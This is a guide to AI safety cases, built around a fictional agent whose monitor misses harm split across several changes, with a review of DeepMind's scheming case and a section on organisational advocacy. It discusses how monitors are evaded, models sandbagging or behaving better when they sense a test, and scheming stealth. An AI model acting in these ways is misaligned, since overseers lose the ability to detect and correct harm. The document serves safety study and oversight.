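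Technical staff also shouldn't take a model's remark about being tested as proof that it behaved better than usual. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link, in openly available models, between detecting a test and behaving differently because of it. The evidence is limited, since the study included few large models and analysed the behaviour of only one in detail. Larch could at least check whether its agent breaks fewer rules in the transcripts where it mentions being tested. If it does, the test results probably overstate how well the agent follows rules.

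### The main types of argument

Clean test runs can't support Larch's whole claim, so the head of safety also needs other arguments. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and sorted the arguments in AI safety cases into types. These types can overlap, and a developer can combine them. The table applies them to Larch.

| Type | Reasoning | Larch's version | What a specialist would question |
|---|---|---|---|
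| Demonstrative | Several layers of protection together keep the system safe | The monitor and the customer's reviewer would both have to miss a harmful change | Whether the same trick gets past both layers |
| Comparative | The system is no worse than a baseline | The agent makes no more harmful changes than last year's version | Whether anyone showed that last year's version was safe |
| Risk-based | The estimated risk is below a threshold | The chance of serious damage is below 1 in 10,000 | Where the estimate and the threshold came from |
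| Causal | The developer found the cause of a failure and removed it | Larch learns why the monitor missed 12 changes and repairs it | Whether the failure had another cause |
| Capability-oriented | The system cannot do the harm, because it lacks the ability or because something prevents it | The agent cannot reach customers' live systems | Whether the tests drew out everything the agent can do, and whether the limits will hold |
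| Normative | The developer followed a recognised standard | The agent passed every test in Larch's safety framework | Whether following the framework makes a system safe |

Larch's safety case assumed that customers' reviewers would catch half of the harmful changes that the monitor missed. But the monitor missed those changes because each looked harmless, and they may look harmless to a human reviewer too. If reviewers catch none of them, 6% of harmful changes get through instead of 3%, and the maximum number of serious attempts for which the claim holds falls from 1/300 to 1/600.

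Lee and colleagues found three common weaknesses in the literature. Comparative arguments often rely on a baseline with no indication of whether anyone had shown it was safe. Many safety cases omit how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence is. At most a tenth of the studies connect their claims to monitoring after release.

The first weakness is an easy mistake to make, and it appears in one of Lee and colleagues' own illustrations. The illustration is an argument that a new language model is safe because it does at least as well on safety benchmarks as widely used models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. This would convince only a reader who already believed that those models were safe for the same purpose.

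### Assurance 2.0

Some safety engineers want a stricter way of building and attacking these arguments. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) sets out a method in which the developer makes a positive case, searches for reasons to doubt it ("defeaters"), and decides what to do about any doubts that remain. Barrett and colleagues used this method for the fictional robotics company's coding agent.

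In the positive case, all the evidence must reach a set level of credibility, and every reasoning step must be deductive, meaning that true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Larch's argument would fail at first because it relies on the unstated warrant that unprompted changes are no harder to spot than ordered ones. To make the step deductive, Larch would have to state the warrant as a premise, and someone would then have to find evidence for it.

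The search for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the safety argument, is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The developer records each defeater and how it was dealt with, and continues until no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. One of Diemert and colleagues' interviewees worked for an organisation that had already produced a safety case for each release of its product. The interviewee said that when the team first tried doubting the argument systematically, it found about 25 new problems, roughly a dozen of which were hard to fix.

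Twelve of the 19 interviewees had used defeaters, but they had trouble knowing when to stop looking for them. Specialists also disagree about how much confidence an argument deserves once a defeater has been answered. Some think the answer only restores the earlier level of confidence, while others think the argument then deserves more confidence than before. If Larch took the second view, it could make its case look stronger by listing and answering many easy objections.

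Doubts that remain at the end are called residual doubts, and someone has to accept them or stop the release. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish doubts about the logic, doubts about the evidence, and doubts about whether valid reasoning is sound in the setting where the system will operate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) adds doubts about outside conditions that the developer does not control. For example, a customer might connect Larch's agent to machinery that Larch never considered. One way to manage such doubts is to keep checking the safety case while the system is in use.

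Larch's head of safety should give her staff the counts and the bounds that follow from them, and describe her doubts about the argument in words. She should not combine all this into a score, such as 86% confidence that the top claim is true. Diemert and colleagues found that 13 of the 19 practitioners had a negative opinion of methods that produce such scores, and only two had used such a method on a real system. Some doubted that the methods work, and others thought a number with no basis would be worse than none, because people might trust it.

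### What reviewers found in Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. Stephen Barrett led a team of six that reviewed the safety case using Assurance 2.0, each working about one day a week for three months. Their *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows what specialists do and do not find persuasive.

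DeepMind argues that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It also argues, based on tests, that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. If both claims are true, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

Barrett's team praised DeepMind's clear top-level claim, explicit structure and thoughtful tests, and its decision to publish them. They also liked that DeepMind had identified some defeaters itself. DeepMind argued that the model lacked certain abilities, so it avoided the harder task of proving that the model had good intentions.

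The reviewers were not persuaded that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging a company, which the reviewers considered an intuitive analogy with little evidence behind it. They gave two counterexamples in which nobody had to hide anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

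These examples weaken DeepMind's claim but do not refute it. Knight Capital's loss is too small to count as severe harm under the reviewers' definition, which starts at $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Both failures were also accidents, and someone who wanted to cause one might have to hide their intentions. But that person might need much less skill than DeepMind assumed, since a single change can do enormous damage once ordinary controls fail.

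Barrett's team found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does poorly on DeepMind's tests of stealth and situational awareness, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks these abilities in real use. DeepMind had also not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The reviewers concluded that behavioural tests can't be enough for such a high-stakes decision when nobody understands how the model works inside.

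The safety case also had simpler gaps. DeepMind did not define severe harm, say whether "the model" included tools and memory, or explain what would make the case expire. The case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Larch's claim is more specific, since it includes figures of 100 customers, three months and $10 million of damage.

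The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original safety case was not good enough. In one, they criticised its reliance on tests. In another, they objected to its reliance on human oversight, because an AI system may produce more work than people can check, and people tend to trust automated output. In the last, they argued that testing a product is never enough without evidence about how the organisation builds and manages it.

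Barrett's team set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy. They judged DeepMind's safety case by the standards for a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or had meant it as exploratory research. The review therefore gives good reasons not to rely on this safety case for a high-stakes release, but it does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro can scheme successfully. The reviewers said the gaps in the case reflected the state of the field, and that the case was more explicit than most public justifications.

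### Should the argument begin before the tests?

Feakins and colleagues object that most AI safety cases justify only a finished system. They draw a comparison with aircraft engines. Manufacturers test whether an engine survives hitting a bird, but people consider the engine safe mainly because its designers took steps to reduce danger throughout development. A safety case that begins with the finished product leaves out those steps and may also omit hazards that arise in training or long after release.

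They illustrate the alternative with a model's knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The developer would record that this knowledge comes from the training data and that it can't remove all of it. It would also record how it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, why that training is imperfect, and what further safeguards it added. Someone would have to accept the remaining risk and any side effects of the training, such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

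People who write safety cases for frontier AI can reply that the problem is new and that they have not claimed to have solved it. Buhl and colleagues describe the methods as early-stage and don't claim that their own sketch would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems. They do mention that some industries start the safety case before development and update it throughout the system's life. Their sketch also has an expiry condition, which requires a new case once the system has improved by more than a set margin.

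Lee and colleagues explain that developers do not design a large model's abilities line by line and often discover them only after training, so some justification has to come late. But developers still have to defend the choices they made themselves. Larch chose to build an agent that runs its own changes with little supervision. If it had started its safety case at the design stage, it would have had to defend that choice while it could still easily have required human approval instead. If it started the case in the week of release, it would probably take the choice for granted.

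### Does the format harm reasoning?

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objects to making safety cases the focus of what companies disclose. He argues that writing a safety case is bad for researchers' reasoning because it requires them to argue that a model is safe. He expects companies to pressure researchers to make the company look good, and to go ahead anyway if the researchers can't make a good case.

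Greenblatt would rather have companies publish risk reports that set out the evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments, employees' views and risks the company can't rule out. Independent experts would review each report and check what the company removed from the public version. He admits that companies would still be tempted to play down their problems.

Greenblatt also considers a serious counterargument, that developers should have to prove safety and stop if they can't. The argument is that evidence about new models is scarce and companies can avoid looking for bad news. If the public debate is about whether anyone has compelling evidence of danger, often no one will, and companies will take that as permission to continue. Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers. But he predicts that an emphasis on safety cases would mostly produce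 bad ones, and that pointing out their flaws would not be enough to make anyone stop. He thinks this emphasis would also make employees less likely to look for evidence of risk.

A commenter on Redwood Research's blog replied that the document's name would hardly change what researchers wrote, and that calling it a risk report would give them little more reason to discuss extreme dangers. Feakins and colleagues say that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's criticism applies to badly done safety cases.

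In *Zen and safety cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that the safety case for Britain's Nimrod military aircraft missed obvious risks, and that the official review of the aircraft recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases". According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence and other authorities considered risk cases but rejected them.

Anthropic's first risk report ran to 104 pages, but *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on a public forum, found some risks conspicuously missing. It proposed adding a section listing the risks the company had not considered and explaining why.

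Greenblatt and the reader are both guessing, without data, about how researchers behave. Greenblatt's worry seems plausible, since Barrett's team and the practitioners who used defeaters found problems by trying to refute an argument. He still suggests that developers might write a safety case, include it in the risk report and let others criticise it there. Larch could do this by having one engineer write the safety case and another, whose pay does not depend on the launch, write the strongest case against it. The rest of the technical staff should receive both, along with the transcripts.

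## How staff win support for safety work inside a company

One of Larch's engineers has read the transcripts of the monitor's twelve misses and thinks he knows how to prevent them. The monitor checks each change separately, so it misses harm that the agent has spread across several. He wants two colleagues for two months to build a version that checks a series of changes together. The head of safety likes the idea but has nobody to spare, and the colleagues the engineer wants work for a product manager who is busy preparing the launch. He therefore has to persuade people who don't report to him.

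Researchers have mostly studied how staff win support for safety work by interviewing people who work on responsible AI, the corporate field that covers the fairness, transparency, privacy and safety of AI products. The interviewees talk mainly about biased or embarrassing products and rarely about catastrophes. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the companies researchers still need to examine. Staff there may face tighter deadlines and higher stakes, so some of the lessons may not apply to them.

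For *RAI Advocacy*, Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2025) interviewed 22 self-described advocates for responsible AI. Sixteen worked at the same company as two of the researchers. Only eight had responsible AI in their job descriptions, and the rest volunteered or spoke up when something worried them. The researchers identified 14 communication strategies and grouped them under five challenges. Colleagues may not know about responsible AI, may not see why it matters for their product, may regard the advocate as an opponent, may be unable to tell whether their product has a problem, or may not know what to do about one.

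It helps to know which challenge applies. The product manager at Larch has heard about the twelve misses, so repeating them would achieve little. He probably doesn't see why failures in an artificial test should matter to his launch.

### Choosing whom to approach

The person who notices a problem is sometimes not the best person to raise it. One of Duran and colleagues' interviewees described how to reach a leader who cares a lot about customer feedback. The advocate finds out who usually brings the leader that feedback, helps set up customer sessions on responsible AI, and has that person present the results. At Larch, that person might be the head of customer support.

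Other advocates win over managers one level at a time, and each manager then needs something to show the next. An interviewee said that allies struggle to pass on a concern without a one-page summary, a slide deck or a recording that explains the problem and proposes a solution. Advocates should probably include their main doubt in this material, because they won't be in the room to mention it.

An advocate's reputation among colleagues also matters. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, interviewed 16 people from 13 companies in the summer of 2023. One interviewee had seen resistant colleagues warm to an advocate who was thoughtful and pleasant to work with over a long period, even in small matters such as following up on emails.

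Many advocates work with the teams that welcome them. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Where no law or company policy required cooperation, the product teams that agreed to work with them often had members with a personal interest in ethics and some time to spare. One of Duran and colleagues' interviewees came to focus on coworkers who already cared, because working with the others was draining. This is understandable, but the most willing team may get help before the team with the most dangerous product.

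### Recasting the concern

Advocates usually restate their concern in terms of what the listener already wants. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees had a standard set of arguments but adjusted them for each listener, because someone in model risk (the staff who check whether a company's models could fail and cost it money) has very different needs and goals from a data scientist.

The new terms needn't be commercial. Another interviewee knew people who cared deeply about AI safety and could be persuaded to care about fairness too, if the case was made in terms of long-term benefit to people rather than compliance. A third interviewee faced a team that wanted to collect as much data as possible, and argued that users would talk more to a product that explained itself, which would give the team more data. That argument also encourages the team to collect more data, which a privacy specialist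 might not want.

Several of the strategies that Duran and colleagues describe work only if the advocate has judged the listener correctly:

- Executives are used to plans with stages. One advocate showed them a table that rated the company's practices as "crawl", "walk" or "run". It had 50 rows, all red and all at "crawl". When the executives asked how to get to "walk", the advocate told them how long it would take and how many people it would need.
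- Some product teams think of responsible AI as extra work. An advocate pointed out to one such team that it had already decided not to run AI on confidential emails, and that this was a responsible AI safeguard.
- Teams that have never been through a review may expect a veto. "I'm not here to block you," one advocate would tell them, before offering to help them ship a more responsible product.
- Some people react badly to the term "responsible AI" itself. With them, one advocate dropped the term and asked them to imagine three things going wrong in a year's time and how they might reduce the risk.

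Three of Wang and colleagues' interviewees recommended combining a number with a story about what a user experiences. The engineer could give the 6% miss rate, then take the product manager through one of the twelve transcripts, change by change. But some problems can't be quantified honestly. Duran and colleagues heard from a researcher whose boss wanted to know how much carbon a proposed research project would remove, which was impossible to say.

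### One concern, three versions

The engineer might describe the same gap in the monitor to three colleagues as follows.

| Listener | What he says | What he leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Another engineer | The monitor scores each change separately, and in all twelve misses the agent had split the harm across several changes. If the monitor could read the last 50 changes together, it should spot most of them. | Who would get hurt, how badly, and why this is more urgent than other interesting problems |
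| The product manager | Customers will ask what the monitor misses. If we start the repair now, we can tell them we found a gap and are closing it, and we are less likely to need an emergency fix in the middle of the trial. | Harm to people who are not customers, and the chance that the repair won't work |
| The company's lawyer | We have written evidence that the monitor misses this kind of change. If one of them causes damage after release, a court may ask why we knew about it and did nothing. | How likely the damage is, and any harm that nobody could sue over |

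Each version is true, but each listener could accept it and still not get the monitor fixed. The other engineer could agree that the problem is fascinating and leave it for next year. The product manager could tell the sales team to stop mentioning the monitor. The lawyer could add a warning to the contract, or ask staff to stop writing down what the monitor misses. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees said that companies fear even weak lawsuits because a court may force them to hand over embarrassing documents. The interviewee also said that companies are sometimes unsure whether responsible AI work itself creates legal risk.

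The engineer can guard against this by using the same two sentences in all three versions. In the first, he would state that the monitor misses harm spread over several changes, and in the second, he would ask for two people for two months to fix it. He can then give each listener different reasons without changing the request.

### When the listener resists

Careful preparation doesn't always work. Early in their career, one of Duran and colleagues' interviewees prepared a presentation for an executive and refined the business argument with their managers. They argued that the company should care about responsible AI because its customers did. The executive took this as a claim that the company's technology was racist and kept returning to that, although the presenter tried to talk about customers. In other settings, the interviewee had found that stories from their own life, including growing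 up in East Africa, could help people recognise a problem. Duran and colleagues warn, however, that when advocates draw on their identities, coworkers may use those identities against them.

Advocates often respond to resistance by asking for less. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees persuades teams to delay a release by a fixed number of weeks, during which they must show that they are working on the problem. Teams accept this because they know when the delay will end. But Wang and colleagues point out that the team's effort doesn't help users if the product still harms them. Larch's engineer could accept a four-week limit but ask for a test at the end. For example, the new monitor might have to catch at least ten of the twelve changes that the old one missed and also do well on new changes.

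Compromises may also leave the original problem in place. An applied scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues about an ethics team that wanted to restrict sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product. The product team refused because it saw the feature as an exciting one to sell, but it accepted the ethics team's stricter recommendations for other parts of the system.

An advocate can cite the company's policy on responsible AI if it has one, and some companies have a committee that can block a release. But many of the people Duran and colleagues interviewed preferred to try other methods first. One compared policy to a hammer and advised tapping a nail gently until it holds, in the hope that somebody else will drive it in.

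All these accounts come from the advocates, who may misremember what happened or give themselves too much credit. The interviewers did not ask the executives and product managers what had changed their minds. People who had given up on advocacy were also less likely to volunteer for interviews. Controlled experiments would provide better evidence, but only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included them. A company could run one by randomly assigning managers different versions of the same funding request and recording which versions they approved.

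### Reasons that move leaders

Larger requests usually need approval from someone senior. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners in many studies named four ways to persuade teams or leaders to support responsible AI.

The first is to make the work easier. People are more likely to adopt a safety tool that fits into their existing routine, and advocates can attach their request to a change already under way. Wang and colleagues interviewed someone who got a change made while the company was moving to new hardware. Larch's engineer might offer to rebuild the monitor during an update the product team has already planned.

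Advocates also argue that responsible products increase long-term profit by preserving customers' trust, protecting the brand and reducing future legal costs. But these benefits are distant. Ten of Wang and colleagues' 16 interviewees said that responsible AI ultimately came second to financial success and the usefulness of the product.

Deng and colleagues treat customer demand as a separate reason because it concerns what particular customers want now, rather than returns in general. In two of the studies they reviewed, work on explaining AI systems gained support once advocates had shown that customers wanted it. A request from one large bank to see how Larch tests its monitor might therefore help the engineer win support more than a page about the value of trust would.

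Regulation may be the strongest reason staff can give for safety work, and laws that have not yet taken effect can also help. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said that one lawyer who says something is legally required can override any amount of disagreement from executives. But some laws can also hinder safety work by restricting the collection of data on characteristics such as gender, which a company may need to measure whether its system treats people unfairly.

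Several of these arguments rely on fear of bad publicity, which all of Wang and colleagues' interviewees mentioned. Six found it useful to have a list of other companies' public failures ready. But the same fear can also make companies secretive. One interviewee's company was working on responsible AI but avoided any visible sign of it, in case journalists criticised the attempt.

### What the business case leaves out

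Ahlawat and colleagues conclude that these methods produce "minimum viable ethics", a play on "minimum viable product", the most basic version of a product that a company can launch. Their interviewees could change products when they presented a concern as a matter of regulation, product quality or an urgent crisis, but they rarely won support for anything else. A manager who worked on fairness said it was virtually impossible to get work done if it addressed no near-term legal risk and clearly made the product perform worse.

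One interviewee, an engineer at a social media company, wanted to promote better local content about civic life. The product team resisted because such a small amount of content would not affect its main targets. Another interviewee's team had worked on transparency and explanations until the company moved it to legal compliance. The interviewee felt the team was now doing the right thing for the business, but not for the people who would use the products.

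This can happen even if everyone is honest. Suppose Larch has two problems, each of which would cost $200,000 to fix. The monitor holds back too many harmless changes, so Larch expects to lose $500,000 in subscriptions. The monitor also misses split changes, which will cause $1 million of damage on average. But $900,000 of this damage falls on people who use the customers' software and will never trace the harm to Larch, so Larch expects to lose only $100,000. The business case therefore supports only the first repair, although the second would prevent twice as much loss.

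The engineer could make the second repair look worthwhile by assuming a scandal that costs Larch another $200,000. Nobody could easily prove him wrong, but the product manager would learn to distrust his numbers. If his only argument for the repair is that customers want it, he will have no argument left if a survey shows that they don't, even though the monitor will be just as unreliable.

Deng and colleagues report that practitioners in many studies thought profit-based arguments tended to produce superficial compliance, and that some researchers found companies adopting fairness tools mainly for public relations. Wang and colleagues admit that the strategies they list may too readily accommodate existing conditions.

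Advocates can reasonably argue that the alternative is often to achieve nothing. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees, who tries to steer teams rather than block them, accepted that this would never produce radical change but thought it better than having teams ignore the advice. Small successes can also lead to larger projects. An engineer told Ahlawat and colleagues that a fix for sensitive content, built for high-risk periods such as elections or unrest, had led to a broader project on such content.

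It seems sensible to use the business case when the company would bear the loss, and to say openly when it would not. Larch's engineer could give the product manager both figures, $100,000 for Larch and $1 million for everyone. If the product manager says no, the engineer can send the same figures to whoever has the authority to accept the remaining risk.

### The gap between policy and practice

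Staff can win the argument for a safety measure without changing the product. Sociologists call it "decoupling" when an organisation's formal policies, daily practices and results don't match. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two forms. In the first, a company has a policy but staff don't follow it. This would happen if Larch's rules required a test of the monitor before every release and nobody ran the test. In the second, staff follow the policy but it does little to achieve its purpose. This would happen if testers ran the test every time and the product team released the agent whatever the result.

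Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. The workers described the product teams as mostly friendly and willing to help, but still struggled to get their recommendations carried out. Companies organised their work around product launches, so they tended to neglect ethics work that might delay one. They rewarded measurable results, and the benefits of ethics work were hard to measure. They also reorganised their teams so often that ethics workers lost touch with the people they had persuaded.

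Formal procedures did not always ensure that companies acted on a team's findings. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed an applied scientist at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. The scientist said that when their team was brought in before a major launch, it was told, "You have 3 months before we ship," and that it should do its best but its findings would not matter. Another interviewee's team had added a fairness measure to the company's standard testing system, but found that getting people to act on it was a separate problem.

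Later studies are somewhat more encouraging. Deng and colleagues found that research from 2023 onwards more often describes dedicated roles, routine fairness tests, mandatory checklists and internal audits. At some companies, good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets. In one of the studies they reviewed, a researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought AI ethics was being taken more seriously than before. Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence of change than comparing different groups, though it still relies on their perceptions.

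These improvements mostly concern the first form of decoupling. A mandatory checklist makes staff more likely to follow the policy, but it doesn't necessarily make their products safer. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company creates committees and documents that satisfy a regulator without changing what it builds. More than 120 of the 161 studies, including some from 2024 and 2025, mention that companies often give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Duran and colleagues found that advocacy was still necessary despite formal policies. One interviewee complained that leaders said they loved responsible AI but did not include it in the company's goals or give people much recognition for it.

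### The cost to the advocate

When a company does not enforce a policy, individuals have to do it themselves. Ali and colleagues found that people who raised ethical concerns took on considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. The situation may be worse than the interviews suggest, since many of the more than 150 people the researchers contacted declined to take part, some because of confidentiality agreements or advice from their company's lawyers.

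Staff who talked to researchers often described exhaustion. One of Duran and colleagues' interviewees said that repeatedly asking for resources and being turned down had hurt their self-esteem. Many did safety work on top of their normal jobs. Specialists have a different problem. A company often has only one responsible AI team, so a specialist with a bad manager can't move to another team and keep doing the same work, according to one of Wang and colleagues' interviewees. Several of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees were laid off, some after the interview.

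Companies can make advocates less dependent on favours by having them share performance targets with product teams. Some of the ethics teams that Ahlawat and colleagues studied agreed on such targets, which helped them get more consistent cooperation. If the product manager at Larch were responsible for the monitor's catch rate as well as the launch date, he would have his own reason to lend the engineer two people.

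## What executives and boards need before they approve

At Larch, only the chief executive and the board can accept the remaining risk. They will get a recommendation a few pages long, based on a longer report, which is based on someone's reading of the tests. They won't read 200 transcripts themselves, so they need to know what they would be accepting and what the recommendation's writers left out.

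### The route to approval

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, handles its most severe risks. Staff test a model for dangerous capabilities and report on the results and the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews these reports, assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and recommends whether to deploy the model. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

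OpenAI's leadership has to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says its safeguards also address many smaller harms. But a director told only that the risk of severe harm is acceptably low learns nothing about the risk of a $5 billion software failure.

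A company can change its own safety standard. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a "Critical" threshold for models that could create a new kind of severe threat. If a model reached it, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing such thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and said in *Path to Astra* that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. The new standards may well be stricter, since OpenAI also announced tougher safeguards and more monitoring. Directors should still ask whether the company set the standard before or after it saw the results.

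OpenAI has since added more points at which someone can stop a model. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. The advisory group "may" review these decisions, so it is unclear how many it sees.

Other developers assign approval differently. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board and the company's outside Trust. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework required a corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before general release.

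The reporting line for safety staff also matters. In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety department under a vice president responsible for both research and safety, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. The chief research officer said this would involve safety engineers earlier in decisions about models and products. In August the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's AI-generated summary, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Involving safety engineers earlier could make products safer, but their warnings may now have to go through an executive who is also responsible for research progress. The board therefore needs a way to hear from safety staff directly.

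### What disappears on the way up

Suppose that four people at Larch describe the monitor in turn, each working from the previous version:

1. A tester writes: "The monitor caught 188 of the 200 harmful changes we ordered. In all twelve misses, the agent had split the harm across several changes. We don't know how often it would attempt harm unprompted."
2. The head of safety's deputy writes: "The monitor caught 94% of harmful changes in testing. It is weaker against changes that the agent splits up."
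3. The advisory group writes: "The monitor catches 94% of harmful changes, and the remaining risk is acceptable for a limited release."
4. The chief executive's office writes: "The agent has passed all required tests and has effective monitoring."

The deputy dropped the gap in the evidence about unprompted harm. The advisory group dropped the known weakness and presented a test result as a general fact about the monitor. The last version doesn't mention any remaining risk, so the board could accept one without knowing it. Nobody lied, and each writer could defend the cut as saving the reader's time.

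A warning is likely to be lost when it passes through a long chain of writers, even if everyone is fairly careful. If each of four writers has an 80% chance of keeping the warning, and their choices are independent, it reaches the board only 41% of the time (0.8 to the fourth power).

People also leave things out because they are afraid. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson listed rigid hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative among the reasons people don't raise safety concerns. Another speaker, Cristina Banks, warned that rewarding workers for having no accidents can lead them to stop reporting accidents. If Larch's chief executive praises teams for clean reports, for instance, the board will learn less from a clean report.

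A short summary can put the bad news first. OpenAI's public *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reduced the safety results to a few main points and began with the fact that the model had crossed the Critical threshold. Larch's head of safety could insist that the sentence "All twelve misses had the same cause, and we have not repaired it" reach the board unchanged.

### The space shuttle estimates

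In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings were supposed to seal. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

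The record of earlier rockets supported the engineers. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and that with a crew the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

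The shuttle's successes were weak evidence for the managers' figure. It had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last flight. Even at a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row was about 79% (0.99 to the 24th power). The programme ended in 2011 after two losses in 135 flights, about 1 in 68.

Managers had also treated a warning as reassurance. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a sealing ring a third of the way through its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. A safety factor is spare strength for unexpected loads, but the rings weren't supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant the design had failed. Nobody understood why the erosion varied, so nobody could say it would stop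 at a third next time.

For the shuttle's main engines, NASA came to count a turbine blade as a failure only if it broke completely, although American aviation regulators treated a crack as a failure. By NASA's definition, no engine had failed. Feynman conceded that inspecting for cracks and replacing damaged blades might be safe enough, but he doubted that anyone knew how fast the cracks would grow. Larch would be defining failure in a similar way if it set the monitor's required catch rate at 90% after seeing that it caught 94%.

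Engineers also disagreed with each other about the risk, so the dispute was not simply between careful engineers and reckless managers. For the shuttle's main engines alone, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated a failure rate of 1 in 300, an independent engineer thought it was 1 or 2 in 100, and engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, said 1 in 10,000. The Rocketdyne estimate was closer to management's figure of 1 in 100,000 than to Marshall's.

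Feynman gave two possible reasons for management's figure. Managers may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep their funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their own engineers. Better briefings would help managers who had misunderstood the risk, but if managers understood it and hid it, someone else would need to check what they told the government.

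The appendix can't show that executives at AI companies are overconfident. Feynman studied one government agency after a disaster, when everyone knew where to look for warnings. He could also compare the estimates with records of thousands of rocket flights and 250,000 seconds of engine operation. Nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes caused by AI models, so a gap between engineers' and executives' estimates at Larch wouldn't show which group was right. Some AI executives have technical backgrounds and may question the engineers more effectively than NASA's managers did.

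Larch can still borrow two practices from the story. The board could ask engineers and executives for separate written estimates before they discuss the release, so that it would see a thousandfold gap if there was one. It could also copy the shuttle's software team, whose checking Feynman praised highly. An independent group examined the programmers' work as an adversary would, and any error found at that stage was treated as serious and investigated. Even so, managers had recently suggested cutting back these expensive tests because they thought them unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history.

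### Testing whether the decision-maker understands

A director who receives an accurate paper may still not understand it. Barrett and colleagues want the person who makes the decision to show that they understand four things:

- the safety case
- the system and the setting in which it will operate
- the decision, including what it is for and what will follow if it is wrong
- the choice of question, meaning why they are making this decision rather than a different one.

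The last of these can undermine the rest. Larch's directors could understand every detail of the case for releasing to 100 customers and never ask why they aren't discussing releasing after the repair instead.

For each of the four, the decision-maker should be able to reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise. Barrett and colleagues devised tests of these abilities for RobotCorp, their fictional robotics company, whose robots work beside people.

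| Ability | A test for RobotCorp's decision-maker | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Reconstruct why the safety team stopped relying on human reviewers to outsmart the agent | The account matches the reasoning in the safety case |
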